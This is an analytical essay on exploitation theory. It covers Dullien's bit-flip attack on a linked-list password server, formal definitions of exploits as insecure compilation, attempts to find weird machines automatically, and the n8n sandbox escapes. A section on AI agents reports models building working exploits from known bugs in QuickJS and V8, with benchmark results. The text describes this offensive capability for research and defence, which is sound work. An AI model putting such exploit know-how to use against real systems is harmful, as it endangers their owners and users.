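cell                        6     7     8      9     10
as stored                 [ 31    32    link ][ D     S   ...
as read after the flip      31  [ 32    link    D ]   S   ...
after step 5                31    32    link    12    S   ...
```

The attacker never learns D. The attacker can predict the number 12 from the program and how many pairs each side has stored. The attack takes nine requests and works practically every time, although the bound allows at most one success in 477 million.

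The two requests after the flip are a short program for the weird machine. The first overwrites the defender's password with a predictable number, and the second reads the secret. As in the Phrack heap attack, the write comes from routine list maintenance on a record that doesn't exist. The attacked program's jumps all go where its programmer intended.

The figures simplify the program by showing a list that grows at the end. The program listing in the preprint and the steps in the appendix to Dullien's slides instead add each new record at the front. In that order, cell 5 would contain 9 after step 3, and flipping a single bit cannot turn 9 into 10.

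But the attack then becomes shorter, because the defender's record already links to the record at 6 after step 2. The attacker can skip step 3, flip that link from 6 to 7 and continue as before, using the secret of the third stored pair as the password.

The figures also number the cells without counting the registers. In the listing, the first record starts at cell 7, so the next two start at 10 and 13. Flipping one bit can't increase an odd number by one, so the attacker would store two pairs before the defender's and flip one bit to change a 10 to an 11. The listing is only a sketch, since it omits the step that removes a retrieved record from the list of used ones. The linked-list program is exploitable in all these versions.

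### Every possible flip in the flat array

One exploit can show that a program is exploitable, but to show that a program isn't, Dullien has to consider every bit flip the attacker could make. He can do this for the flat-array program because it is simple, with a single row of slots.

His strategy is to show that an attacker without the flip can imitate any attacker who has it, using at most 10,000 extra requests. The flip is then worth no more than those requests. He lists five possible effects, shown here with example numbers:

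| Before the flip | After the flip | State | Imitation without a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 40) | (7, 40) | Sane | Retrieve 40 and store (7, 40) |
| (6, 40) and (7, 55) | (6, 40) and (6, 55) | Weird | Retrieve both secrets with the original passwords |
| (6, 40) | (6, 41) | Sane | Retrieve 40 and store (6, 41) |
| (6, 8) | (6, 0) | Weird | Send (0, 0), which also produces the output 0 |
| (8, 40) | (0, 40) | Sane | Retrieve 40, which empties the slot |

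These imitations assume that the attacker knows the password. If the pair belongs to the defender, the attacker doesn't know the password before or after the flip, because flipping the lowest bit of a uniformly random number leaves it uniformly random.

In the second row, the flip leaves two pairs with the password 6. The first request with 6 returns the secret in the earlier slot, and a second returns the other secret. An attacker without the flip can get the same secrets in the same order by sending 6 and 7 in the right order. Anyone who knows one of these passwords can work out the other, because they differ only in the bit the attacker chose to flip.

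After the flip, however, no pair has the password 7, and the attacker might use 7 to store something new. The imitator therefore substitutes a password that neither side ever sends. Such a password always exists, because an attack that used every password would be too long to beat the bound.

Most of the 10,000 requests are used to put a changed pair back in its original slot. The program stores a new pair in the first empty slot, so before storing the changed pair, the imitator fills any earlier gaps with dummy pairs, which it removes afterward. Storing and removing up to 4,999 dummies takes up to 9,998 requests. Retrieving the original pair and storing its changed version takes two more.

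### Checking the final inequality

The proof ends with a contradiction. Let n be the number of requests the attacker sends. Dullien supposes that an attacker with the flip wins with a probability above n/2³¹, as if the password were one bit shorter. The imitator wins at least as often, using up to n + 10,000 requests and no flip, so the original bound applies to the imitator:

```
supposition        P  >  n / 2^31
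original bound     P  ≤  (n + 10,000) / 2^32
```

These two lines contradict each other only if 2n is at least n + 10,000, that is, if n is at least 10,000. The preprint claims a contradiction for every n, but its last step gets this by replacing n/2³¹ with the larger quantity (n + 10,000)/2³¹, and the supposition doesn't imply that P exceeds that.

The proof therefore establishes the original bound for attacks of 10,000 requests or more. For shorter attacks it establishes only the second line, which puts the limit on the attacker's chance of winning between about 2.3 and 4.7 in a million, depending on n. An attacker who sends nine requests wins at most about once in 429,000 games. That limit is over a thousand times higher than the original bound, but the same number of requests against the linked lists wins practically every game. The contrast between the two programs still holds, but the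 claim that the flip isn't worth even one bit doesn't follow for short attacks.

The gap looks repairable, because the 9,998 dummy requests only restore the original slot, and in a sane state the server's answers don't depend on which slot holds a pair. An imitator who ignored slots would need only about two extra requests in the sane cases, and the limit would then be close to (n + 2)/2³².

### What the proof depends on

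Dullien assumes without proof that the flat-array program satisfies the original bound when nobody corrupts its memory. He also states two important lemmas without proof, saying that readers can easily verify them from the code. One describes the half-finished states the program passes through, and the other lists the five effects.

That list leaves out flips in empty slots. Dullien's slides do cover them, assuming that an empty slot contains two zeros. Such a flip doesn't help the attacker. If it puts a password in the slot, the server will answer that password with a 0. If it puts a secret there, the program still treats the slot as empty and eventually overwrites it.

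In the program as listed, however, an empty slot can still hold an earlier client's secret, and a bit flip can make it readable. Suppose the defender has come back and collected S, so the slot contains (0, S). The attacker flips the lowest bit of the 0, sends (1, 1) and receives S. Dullien's game doesn't include this attack because its defender never returns for the secret, but a real server's clients would. One extra instruction to erase the secret too would prevent the attack.

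The proof also depends on the registers being protected. Under the strongest of the three models, where they are not, the flat-array program is exploitable too. Suppose the attacker's secret is in cell 9 and the defender's is in cell 11. The attacker asks for their own secret and pauses the program just before it reads from address 9, which is held in a register. Flipping one bit in that register changes 9 to 11 (1001 to 1011), and the program prints the defender's secret. Real programs often copy registers to the stack, where an attacker who can corrupt memory can change the saved values.

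A more serious limit is that the attacker can flip a bit but can't write a value. An attacker who could overwrite the defender's password with 5 could get the secret by sending (5, 1). Even overwriting one of the password's four bytes would leave only about 17 million possibilities for the other three. Dullien mentions that models where attackers can write bytes or rewrite memory are worth exploring. The flat array offers no protection against these attackers if they can write after the defender has stored the pair.

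The proof works because flipping a bit in an unknown password produces another unknown password. An attacker who could write to memory could instead replace the password with a known one. Many software bugs, including the heap and `printf` bugs described earlier, allow such writes, so the result applies better to hardware faults such as Rowhammer.

The model also keeps the program's code separate from its data, so the attacker can't change the code. On an ordinary PC, both are in the same memory, and flipping a single bit can turn an x86 conditional jump into its opposite. If this happened in a password check, it would accept every wrong password.

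Finally, the program is only 45 lines long, and nobody could list by hand all the effects that a flip might have on a web browser. Still, the example shows that people can precisely define and argue about resistance to memory corruption for a stated program and a stated attacker.

### Why the data structure matters

The flat-array program computes the addresses it reads and writes by counting in a protected register, while the linked-list program takes them from memory that the attacker can corrupt. If the attacker corrupts a password in the array, the program still treats it as a password, and only one pair is affected. Corrupting a link in the list changes how the program interprets the cells after it, so it may treat a secret as a password and a password as a link.

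In his slides, Dullien suggests that a linked list may be enough to let an attacker do anything, if a bit flips in the same memory and the attacker can make the program add and remove records. He asks which data structures programmers can make non-exploitable, and what they would have to give up to do so. The attack on the password server shows one way to exploit a list, but it doesn't establish that lists in general are this dangerous.

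The password server gives up speed by using a flat array. Before it stores a new pair, the flat-array program has to search all 5,000 slots for the password, even when the store is almost empty. The linked-list program searches only the pairs in use and finds a free record at once.

Algorithm researchers had been working on corrupted memory long before Dullien's paper, often with cosmic rays in mind. *Error-Correcting Data Structures* (2008) illustrates how fragile links are with a list that loses its whole second half when its middle link is lost. One remedy is to add redundancy to the links. According to *On the Error Resilience of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (2014), linked lists can be made fault-tolerant with only a constant factor more space and time. If f links or records fail, and f is below a limit chosen in advance, the number of records lost is at most proportional to f log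 f. The paper also notes that a corrupted link is particularly hard to spot when it leads to another record rather than to a meaningless area of memory.

Irene Finocchi and Giuseppe Italiano introduced a more demanding model, the faulty-memory RAM, in 2004. *Exploiting non-constant safe memory in resilient algorithms and data structures* (2013) describes its adversary as able to corrupt up to δ memory cells at any time during the computation, even all at once, and to adapt to what the algorithm does. The original version assumes that only a small, fixed number of cells are safe. *Error-Correcting Data Structures* justifies this assumption by noting that processor registers are robust, much as Dullien does. The adversary is stronger than Dullien's attacker because it can corrupt whole cells and can do so more than once.

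Researchers have designed sorting methods, queues and dictionaries for this model. A dictionary stores values under keys, which is essentially what the password server does. *Selection in the Presence of Memory Faults* (2012) reports an optimal resilient dictionary whose average time per operation grows in proportion to log n + δ, where n is the number of entries. For 5,000 entries the logarithm is only about 12, so a dictionary can survive a few faults without searching every slot, although the formula omits constant factors that could be large. Later work includes *Resilient Level Ancestor, Bottleneck, and Lowest Common Ancestor Queries in Dynamic Trees* (2021), which deals with trees that change.

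These results don't directly answer Dullien's question, because the structures guarantee correct or almost correct answers, but not secrecy. A dictionary's guarantee may allow wrong answers for a few corrupted entries. If one of those entries is the defender's, and the attacker knows what its password has become, the attacker can use it to get the secret even though the guarantee still holds.

Security engineers have tried protecting the links themselves. The Linux kernel's memory allocator disguises each link in its free lists by XORing it with a secret number and with the byte-swapped address where the link is stored. An attacker who overwrites a link without knowing the secret can't control where it will lead.

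Flipping a bit in a disguised link still flips the same bit in the decoded link, because XOR treats every bit separately. Suppose the secret XORed with the address is 45. A link to 6 then appears in memory as 43. Flipping the lowest bit gives 42, which the allocator decodes as 7, so Dullien's flip would have the same effect on a disguised link as on a plain one. InfoSect's *Bit Flipping Attacks Against Free List Pointer Obfuscation* (2020) describes an attack that uses this weakness to make a link decode to an address the attacker chooses. The attacker needs a way to find out when a decoded link is invalid, and the kernel also checks that the link leads to the right region of memory.

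Cryptographic authentication handles bit flips better. The program stores a short code, computed from the data and a secret key, and checks it before using the data. If a bit has flipped, the check fails with very high probability. Some processors can do this for pointers in hardware, and Apple devices use the feature to protect return addresses.

Protecting pointers alone wouldn't be enough for the password server, because an attacker who can write to memory could replace the password directly. *Towards cryptographically-authenticated in-memory data structures* (2022) uses the same hardware to authenticate whole data structures that hold sensitive data. It includes a security proof and reports overheads in realistic software of 3.4 percent for adding and removing items at one end and 6.5 percent for access in any order. A program that detects corruption still has to stop or discard the data.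 The password server could do either without violating its security property, which concerns only secrecy, but a server that must also stay available could not.

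## What do later formal accounts add, and can weird machines be found automatically?

Dullien proved one 45-line program safe against one kind of memory fault, but the proof no longer holds if the attacker can do something the proof's model leaves out. *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* (Vanegue, 2014) had already made a similar point about programs that come with a proof of their own safety.

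### Machines inside proved code

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, lets a recipient check that a program from an untrusted supplier obeys a safety policy before running it. The supplier sends a proof with the program. Constructing the proof is hard, but the recipient only has to check it, which is easy.

Such a proof makes statements about the program's values at chosen points, like the start of a loop. Vanegue objects that it doesn't account for everything the program does between those points. Suppose the proof requires one register to hold a valid address before a function call and another to hold the right result afterward. A second program could satisfy both conditions and do extra computation in between. Vanegue calls two programs that satisfy the same proof "proof-aliased".

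Aliasing is sometimes acceptable. Many programs never write outside their own memory, and a proof of that property is enough for a recipient who wants only that guarantee. Aliasing becomes a problem when people take the proof to mean that the program does nothing beyond its specification, which Vanegue calls a widespread misconception. He considers an ideal system in which each proof fits exactly one program, but then even a harmless optimization would invalidate the proof. He suggests that linear logic, which tracks how often a proof uses each assumption, might offer a workable compromise, but he doesn't develop one.

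Proofs also describe a simplified version of the computer the attacker uses. Vanegue's example is CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. In 2014 its memory model had no general way to describe bit fields, which are numbers of unusual width such as 31 bits, so it couldn't capture what happens when a program converts a 31-bit field to an ordinary 32-bit number.

Vanegue also tried to describe the unintended executions directly. A control-flow graph represents a program as blocks of consecutive instructions, connected by jumps. His "weird control-flow graph" adds fragments of those blocks. If a block contains instructions 1 to 5, a jump to instruction 3 would run only 3, 4 and 5, and an exception might stop the block after instruction 2. An attack is a path through the enlarged graph that brings the program's values closer to the ones the attacker wants.

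This construction's new connections lead from ordinary blocks to fragments, so, read literally, it lacks the paths from one fragment to the next that return-oriented programming needs. It also omits the new instructions that appear when an x86 processor starts decoding one byte late. Vanegue says that a complete definition should include a stack, to model overwritten return addresses, and outputs, to model attacks that leak an address and then use it.

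### Exploits as insecure compilation

Dullien's definition needs an intended machine, which often exists only in the programmer's head. Paykin and colleagues replace it with a program that people can inspect, written in a high-level language called the source language. A compiler translates this program into a target language, such as machine code. An exploit makes the compiled program do something that the source language doesn't allow.

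Their definition separates a vulnerable component, V, from its context, which is everything around it, including other code and, in some languages, the input. C[V] is the whole program formed by putting V in context C. V↓ is the compiled form of V, and B stands for behavior, such as the set of all possible records of a program's inputs and outputs. The attacker supplies a context A in the target language, from some class of attackers 𝒜. Attackers in one class might be able to write to memory but not redirect jumps.

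```
Exploit(V)  =  { A in 𝒜 : no source context C has B(C[V]) ↦ B(A[V↓]) }

WM(V)       =  { B(A[V↓]) : A in Exploit(V) }
```

The arrow ↦ means "corresponds to" and is needed because two languages may express the same behavior differently, for example as "true" in one and 1 in the other. In words, an attacker context is an exploit if no context in the source language could produce the same behavior. The weird machine, WM(V), is the set of behaviors that attackers gain in this way.

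SQL injection shows how this works. In the source language, a program reads an integer called `uid` and looks up the user with that number. The compiled version reads a piece of text and attaches it to the end of a query:

```
"SELECT * FROM Users WHERE UserId = " + uid
```

| Text the attacker enters | What the database returns | Integer with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| `7` | User 7 | 7 |
| `3 + 4` | User 7 | 7 |
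| `0 OR true` | Every user | None |

The last input, Paykin and colleagues' example, makes the condition true for every row, so the database returns the whole table. No integer can make the source program do this. The second input isn't an integer either, but it isn't an exploit because entering 7 has the same effect. If user 7 were the only user, entering 7 would also return the whole table. The last input would still be an exploit, because Paykin and colleagues define a query's behavior as its results on every possible database.

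The compiler can also make a program exploitable when the programmer has made no mistake. In Java, a class can contain an inner class, which may use the outer class's private data. The Java virtual machine, which runs compiled Java, did not support inner classes, so compilers up to at least Java 8 added a hidden function that gave the inner class access to the data. Java source code outside the class cannot call this function, but an attacker who writes compiled code by hand can use it to change the private data.

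Whether a programmer's mistake makes a program exploitable depends on what is treated as the source. If the source is an abstract description of the intended server, the attack on the server whose programmer forgot to compare passwords is an exploit, because the compiled program departs from that description. If the source is the faulty C program, there is no exploit, because the compiled program follows the C code exactly. Paykin and colleagues accept that a program designed to store passwords unprotected can count as unexploitable. Their account is more precise about intention than Dullien's, but it only applies where a suitable source program exists, which rules out a trained neural network, for instance.

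### When a compiler has no exploits

A trace is a record of one run of a program. Some security properties concern single traces, such as "the program never prints a negative number". Others require comparing traces. For example, a program keeps a secret if changing the secret doesn't change what an outsider sees, and checking this takes more than one trace. A hyperproperty is a property of a program's whole set of traces.

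Paykin and colleagues prove that a compiler has no exploits exactly when it preserves every hyperproperty against every attacker. This means that if a component has a hyperproperty in every source context, its compiled form must keep it in every target context. The theorem follows from earlier work on secure compilation by Abate and colleagues, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose an attack breaks a property that V has in every source context. No source context can then match the attack, so it is an exploit.
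2. Now suppose an attack is an exploit. Take the property "V behaves as it would in some source context". V has this property in every source context, and the attack breaks it.

The property in the second step may be one that nobody cares about. In Paykin and colleagues' simplest example, the source language has no negative numbers, the target language allows them, and a program prints a number x. An attacker in the target language can make the program print −3, which is an exploit. The programmer could add a check so that the program prints nothing if x is negative, but printing nothing is still an exploit because the source program always prints something. Printing 0 for negative numbers removes the exploit.

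Most programmers would consider rejecting a bad number at least as safe as replacing it with 0. The definition also counts running out of memory as an exploit if the source language assumes unlimited memory. Dullien avoids such results by asking the designer to choose the security properties, but the designer then has to write them down.

### Three difficult cases

The two accounts can also disagree about familiar programming errors. C leaves some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The compiled program still does something when it reaches one, and attackers can learn what it does.

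Paykin and colleagues describe a harmless case. A function receives the address of a 32-bit number but reads 64 bits from there, so it also reads the neighboring number. C doesn't define this behavior, but the function also received the second number's address and could have read both legally. A source context can produce the same result, so the read isn't an exploit. They say Dullien's account would count it as one, but this seems too strong because Dullien requires a broken security property and the read breaks none. At most, the program passes through a weird state.

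The second case is a password leak. A C function contains the password "weird" and stores it right after an eight-byte array that holds the user's guess. The attacker copies the eight characters 12345678 into the array, so the zero byte that ends the text falls on the first byte of the password's storage. The function then copies "weird" there and erases the zero byte. When it reports the wrong guess, it keeps printing past the end of the array:

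```
Wrong password: 12345678weird
```

Surprisingly, this isn't an exploit under Paykin and colleagues' main definition, because a source context that happened to contain the word "weird" could produce the same output. The context they give doesn't work as printed, because it is meant to add the missing text after the function returns, but the function ends the whole program when the password is wrong. But a context could print the full message itself and quit before calling the function, so their conclusion still holds.

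Dullien's security game avoids this problem by making attackers commit to a strategy before the defender picks a password. Paykin and colleagues' definition counts the leak as an exploit if the program loads the password from a protected source and the password can differ between runs.

Paykin and colleagues also consider an alternative definition based on full abstraction. A compiler is fully abstract if two components are indistinguishable in every source context exactly when their compiled versions are indistinguishable in every target context. Swapping the positions of the guess and the password in memory makes no difference to legal C code, but it changes what the attack prints. The leak is therefore an exploit under this definition, but so is the harmless 64-bit read, because swapping the two numbers changes its result. They chose their main definition "after some debate" and allow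 that some readers may prefer the alternative.

The third case is a timing attack on a password checker that compares one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The checker takes slightly longer to reject a guess if more of its first characters are correct. The attacker first finds the password's length by timing guesses of different lengths, then finds the characters one by one. Once the length is known, finding a password of eight lowercase letters takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. Without timing, each wrong guess rules out only one of about 209 billion possible passwords.

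A source context could still guess correctly on its 208th attempt by luck, so no single trace proves that an exploit has occurred. But no source context can succeed that quickly for every password. Paykin and colleagues use the attack as an example of an exploit that violates a hyperproperty without violating any property of single traces. They argue this but don't formally prove it.

| Case | Dullien's definition | Main compiler definition | Full abstraction |
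|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless 64-bit read | Not an exploit | Not an exploit | Exploit |
| Leak of a hard-coded password | Exploit, if the password's secrecy is a security property | Not an exploit | Exploit |
| Timing attack | Outside the definition unless timing is an output | Exploit, if the target language includes a clock | Exploit, if the target language includes a clock |

The verdict on timing under full abstraction comes from comparing the checker with one that always takes the same time, because the source language can't distinguish the two.

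### Exploits in a chain of compilers

Real compilers translate a program through several intermediate languages, sometimes dozens. Analyzing one step is easier than analyzing the whole chain, but an exploit in one step doesn't always survive the others. In an extreme case, a later step could turn every program into the same harmless one. A later step might also correct an earlier step's mistake by chance.

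Paykin and colleagues prove that an exploit carries over if the other step is correct, meaning it reproduces the component's behavior exactly, and if the correspondences between the languages fit together suitably. For exploits that show up in a single trace, the other step only has to preserve everything the program could do, and it may add new behavior.

They illustrate this with a chain of four small languages. The first has only natural numbers and true-or-false values. The second resembles C, the third is an assembly language with a stack, and the fourth models hardware with a clock. The first compilation step allows attacks through data, the second allows return-oriented programming, and the third allows timing attacks.

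Their example of a data attack is a loop that only adds:

```
r = y
d = 0
while x ≤ r:
    r = r + a
    x = x + b
    d = d + 1
print d and r
```

In the first language, r can never fall below y, since a can't be negative. The second language uses ordinary integers, so a can be negative. If an attacker sets x to 5, y to 17, a to −5 and b to 0, r falls from 17 to 12, 7 and then 2 over three rounds. The program then prints 3 and 2, the quotient and remainder of 17 divided by 5. The attacker has turned a loop that adds into a division routine without changing any instruction or jump.

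This example looks more like a machine than the definition does, because WM(V) is only a set of behaviors, without states or instructions. An analyst can use it to see what attackers can gain, but not how they would program it. Following a suggestion by Bratus and Shubina, Paykin and colleagues ask whether attackers can build a weird machine's behaviors out of smaller, well-understood ones. They leave that question to future work, and it is also the main difficulty in finding weird machines automatically.

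### Attempts to find the machines themselves

Most program logics are for proving that bugs are absent. They cover everything a program might do and, to be safe, some things it can't do, which causes false alarms. An under-approximate logic covers only behavior that can occur, so it can be used to prove that a bug exists. *An Under-Approximate Relational Logic* (2020) extends this approach to pairs of runs, which many security properties require, and calls the result the first "insecurity logic". The logic is defined for a simple teaching language. Such a logic could make precise the idea that an exploit is a constructive proof, but a tool still has to find the exploit.

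In 2018, Trail of Bits' *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* proposed looking for functions that accept more than their programmers intended. The security company describes functions with Hoare triples, which state what must be true before some code runs and what will be true afterward. Its example is a small function for a linked list:

```
if next is empty:
    next = new_item
return next
```

The programmer expects both arguments to be list items, but the compiled function accepts any address with eight bytes of memory as the item to be updated. Although the function contains no bug, an attacker who controls that address can use it as a weird instruction that reads a value if the memory is nonzero, or writes one if it is zero.

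Trail of Bits proposes fixing this by checking the types of both items while the program runs. As printed, the check would catch only null pointers, because it converts each pointer to the type it already has at compile time, and C++ does no run-time test for such a conversion.

The company planned to trace how data flows through a program, reconstruct the heap's layout and look for code whose effects an attacker can control. It wanted only Turing-complete pieces of code, which would exclude its own linked-list example. The article says the necessary tools don't yet exist, and it reports no results.

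A later US government program, DARPA's *AIMEE*, aimed to use machine learning and related methods to detect unintended computation in a system's design before anyone built the system. One project, Galois' *SEEC*, started from Paykin and colleagues' definition. It planned to use program synthesis, in which a solver searches for a program that meets given conditions, to find an attacker context that no source context can match. DARPA now lists AIMEE as complete, but neither the AIMEE page nor the SEEC page reports any findings.

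The second program, HARDEN, was meant to develop practical tools for finding and disrupting weird machines. Bratus was its program manager when DARPA (2022) announced the teams. ExecutiveBiz lists eight teams and a four-year duration. DARPA's *Hardening Development Toolchains Against Emergent Execution Engines* claims that chains of weird instructions are often robust and work across products from different vendors. If so, a tool that found such a chain in a common design could help protect many products. These announcements describe plans and include no results showing whether such a tool works.

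DARPA has published results for a different task, finding and repairing ordinary bugs. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, automated systems in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found 18 real ones that the organizers hadn't planted. Removing a bug may stop attackers from reaching a weird machine, but a tool can do this without working out what the machine could do.

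### What AI agents can build

Language models have made more measurable progress at turning a known bug into an exploit. An early study, *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), tested three leading agents on 80 known web vulnerabilities. The agents did well on simple flaws in software libraries but consistently failed on services that had several components and required a login.

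A few months later, Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits for six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six, and Opus 4.5 solved four. Both turned the flaw into functions for reading and changing the interpreter's memory, then used these functions as weird instructions to program their exploits.

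In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a file although Heelan had removed the interpreter's file functions and enabled several modern defenses. GPT-5.2 succeeded by chaining seven function calls through the C library's procedure for closing a program. The run took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan had not seen the technique described before, though he suspects experienced exploit writers know it.

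Heelan attributes the success to the fact that exploit writing can be treated as a search, in which an agent tries many approaches on its own computer and checks each one automatically. For example, to test an exploit that should open a command shell, a program tells the shell to make a network connection. The interpreter can't normally make connections, so if one arrives, the exploit has worked. He cautions that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and that the exploits used known gaps in the defenses.

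*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested the harder case, using 41 known bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each agent received a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and had three attempts of up to 300 turns. V8 confines its objects to a region of memory called the sandbox, so an attacker who can corrupt objects there still has to reach the rest of the process.

The benchmark tests weird instructions directly. If an agent claims that it can read any address, the grader puts a random number outside the sandbox and asks the agent's function to retrieve it. The function must succeed in three rounds with different memory layouts. The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which some of the models reached each stage in the main test:

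| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the bug | Built a weird instruction inside the sandbox | Built one that works outside it | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, did far better than the eight public models. But on 14 of the 35 bugs where it built a weird instruction inside the sandbox, it never built one that worked outside the sandbox. So triggering a bug and building a useful machine from it are separate skills, as exploit writers have long said. GPT-5.5 also ran code of its choice on one bug when using OpenAI's own command-line tool.

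These agents search for one route to a goal, starting from a bug that someone else has identified. They don't map the weird machine or show what it can't do. Heelan wants AI companies to report how much computation they spend attacking difficult targets such as the Linux kernel, even if the attacks produce no exploits. Publishing failed searches would help correct the bias toward successful ones, but a failed search is little evidence that a stronger attacker would also fail. For example, on 17 of the V8 bugs, all eight public models failed in every version of the test, but Mythos Preview succeeded.

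## Why does blocking one exploitation technique usually leave the machine in place?

When DEP stopped attackers from running injected code, they chained together code already in the target instead. The same bugs still put the target into a weird state, from which it kept processing inputs. DEP had removed only one way of using that state. Dullien thinks this outcome is typical and that his account of exploits as programs explains it.

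### Banning an idiom

He compares a defense that breaks one technique to a ban on one idiom of a programming language. If a company banned `for` loops, its programmers would use `while` loops, and their software would do the same things. Similarly, many programs for a weird machine can violate the same security property. An attacker can probably do without the banned idiom unless it is both important and unavoidable.

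The ban forces the attacker to find a substitute, which takes work. Dullien worries that the attacker has to do this work only once and can then reuse the substitute in every later attack on the same target.

He has similar doubts about adding more defenses based on randomness. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) loads a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, which makes its weird machine harder to program. But someone who attacks the same target repeatedly may find pieces of an exploit that work in any layout, and an attacker who can read memory can work out the layout. The FORCEDENTRY exploit did this with address arithmetic performed inside an image.

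Dullien prefers defenses that detect a large class of weird states and stop the program quickly, whatever the attacker planned to do next. One example is the stack cookie, a secret number that the compiler places between a function's buffers and its return address. Before the function returns, it checks the number and stops the program if the number has changed. Aleph One's 255 letters would have overwritten the cookie before reaching the return address, so the check would have stopped the program whether the attacker wanted to run shellcode, call a library function or start a chain of gadgets.

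A stack cookie still covers only one class of corruption. The heap write described in Phrack could change a return address without touching the cookie next to it. So detecting weird states differs from banning an idiom only in degree, depending on how many possible exploits the check would catch.

### Control-flow integrity

Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts a program's jumps and returns to those its design allows. A return-oriented exploit makes return instructions jump to code that made no matching call, so perfect CFI would stop it.

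Perfect control-flow integrity (CFI) would not have protected Dullien's password server. Neither version makes a jump its programmer didn't intend, yet the linked-list version leaks the defender's secret after one bit flip. Security researchers call such attacks data-only because they change the values a program works on without changing its jumps.

Attackers usually hijack a jump so that they can program the processor instead of the weird machine. Control-flow integrity (CFI) makes that switch harder, so they may have to carry out the whole attack on the weird machine. Dullien thinks perfect CFI obviously prevents only arbitrary requests to the operating system that are out of sequence with the program's normal behavior. How much this helps depends on the target. It could stop an attacker from opening a command shell through a program that never opens one, but a server that normally sends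 out secrets can leak them without making any unusual request to the operating system.

### The n8n expression sandbox

A series of flaws in n8n, a workflow automation platform, shows what happens when a defender keeps blocking techniques one by one. Its users write expressions, short pieces of JavaScript that fill in values such as a customer's email address. For years the server ran these expressions in the same process that held the key to every stored password, with a sandbox meant to limit them to the workflow's data.

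Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, argue that this sandbox was a weird machine whose instructions were the features of JavaScript. They work for Pillar Security, a security vendor, and found several of the flaws themselves, so they have an interest in showing that such sandboxes fail. By their account, the sandbox worked in three stages:

1. A parser turned the expression into a syntax tree. Each node of the tree has a type, such as a function call or an addition.
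2. A rewriter looked for names that might refer to something on the server and redirected them to a controlled set of data. It chose what to do by looking at the type of the node directly above the name.
3. n8n compiled the result into a function and ran it, with further checks on what the function tried to use.

The rewriter handled 25 node types, but the specification Cohen and Fogel compared it with defines 72. For any type it didn't handle, it left the name unchanged, so the name referred to the real object on the server.

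Researchers reported at least eight escapes in under nine months. Each let someone with permission to edit workflows run code on the server. Severity scores go up to 10.

| First reported or published | What the expression used | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| December 19, 2025 | Direct access to an object of the server's runtime | 9.9 |
| December 21 | Text templates combined with an arrow function, a compact way to write a function | 9.4 |
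| December 24 | A function call that redefines properties | 9.4 |
| January 27, 2026 | The rarely used `with` statement | 9.9 |
| February 7 | Spread syntax, which unpacks a list or an object | 9.4 |
| July 15 | An arrow function combined with a built-in function | 8.7 |
| July 22 | Property names computed at run time | 8.9 |
| September 8 | Replacement of a built-in function that the sandbox itself used | 7.7 |

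n8n responded quickly. It patched the December 21 escape within two days, but Cohen and Fogel reported another a day later. In January, n8n released a version with nine security fixes. Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, then described an escape that he and his colleagues at the security company JFrog had found despite the hardening.

None of the nine fixes stopped the February escape either. Cohen and Fogel say that all nine checked the expression as it ran, and that the escape happened earlier, during rewriting. (They also list wider syntax coverage among the nine, which doesn't quite fit that description.) The rewriter had no entry for spread syntax. n8n's programmers used TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, but the compiler accepted the list of types as complete because the type definitions it relied on put spread syntax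 in a separate category.

Public records support the main dates. MITRE's *n8n* (2026) is the February escape's entry in the CVE catalog, a public list of known software flaws. It gives a publication date of February 25 and the same severity score and fixed versions as Cohen and Fogel. n8n's bulletin about those versions lists seven flaws, five of them critical. n8n's earlier *Security Advisory* confirms that people had found further escapes after the first. As many as ten researchers received credit for those, according to The Hacker News' *Critical n8n Flaw CVE-2026-25049 Enables System Command Execution via Malicious Workflows* (2026).

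Cohen and Fogel say that every patch was correct for the escape it addressed. But Çelik, who reported the original flaw, says in *n8n RCE(s)* that n8n's second attempt at a fix contained a logic error that let his earlier trick work again. Some of the bypasses may therefore reflect ordinary mistakes in patches as well as the weakness of the approach.

Another firm, Security Joes, found the July 15 escape while probing the February fix. By then the rewriter had an entry for arrow functions, but the entry did nothing. The researchers combined this gap with another in the later checks, which inspected property names written directly in the expression but missed names passed to a built-in function. The Hacker News' *n8n Sandbox Escape Lets Workflow Editors Run OS Commands* (2026) confirmed the arrow-function gap from the source code, but not the complete exploit.

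### Two correct stages that are unsafe together

A separate n8n flaw needed no account at all. It was in web forms, where a later page can repeat what a visitor typed on an earlier one. n8n processed such a page twice. The first pass filled in the visitor's answers, and the second looked for expressions in the result and ran them. Suppose a visitor gives their name as `{{ 2 + 3 }}`. In simplified form, the page changes as follows:

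```
page as designed         Thank you, {{ name }}!
after the first pass     Thank you, {{ 2 + 3 }}!
after the second pass    Thank you, 5!
```

The first pass inserts the visitor's text without running it, which is the right way to handle untrusted text. The second pass runs any expressions on the page, which is safe as long as only the workflow's designer can put them there. Someone who audits either pass alone will find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from expressions in the visitor's text that the first pass leaves intact and the second pass runs.

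More generally, two stages that each meet their specification are safe together only if the first guarantees whatever the second assumes. Whether both stages are "correct" therefore depends on what their specifications require. If n8n had required the first pass to neutralize any expression in a visitor's answer, the flaw would have been an ordinary bug in that pass.

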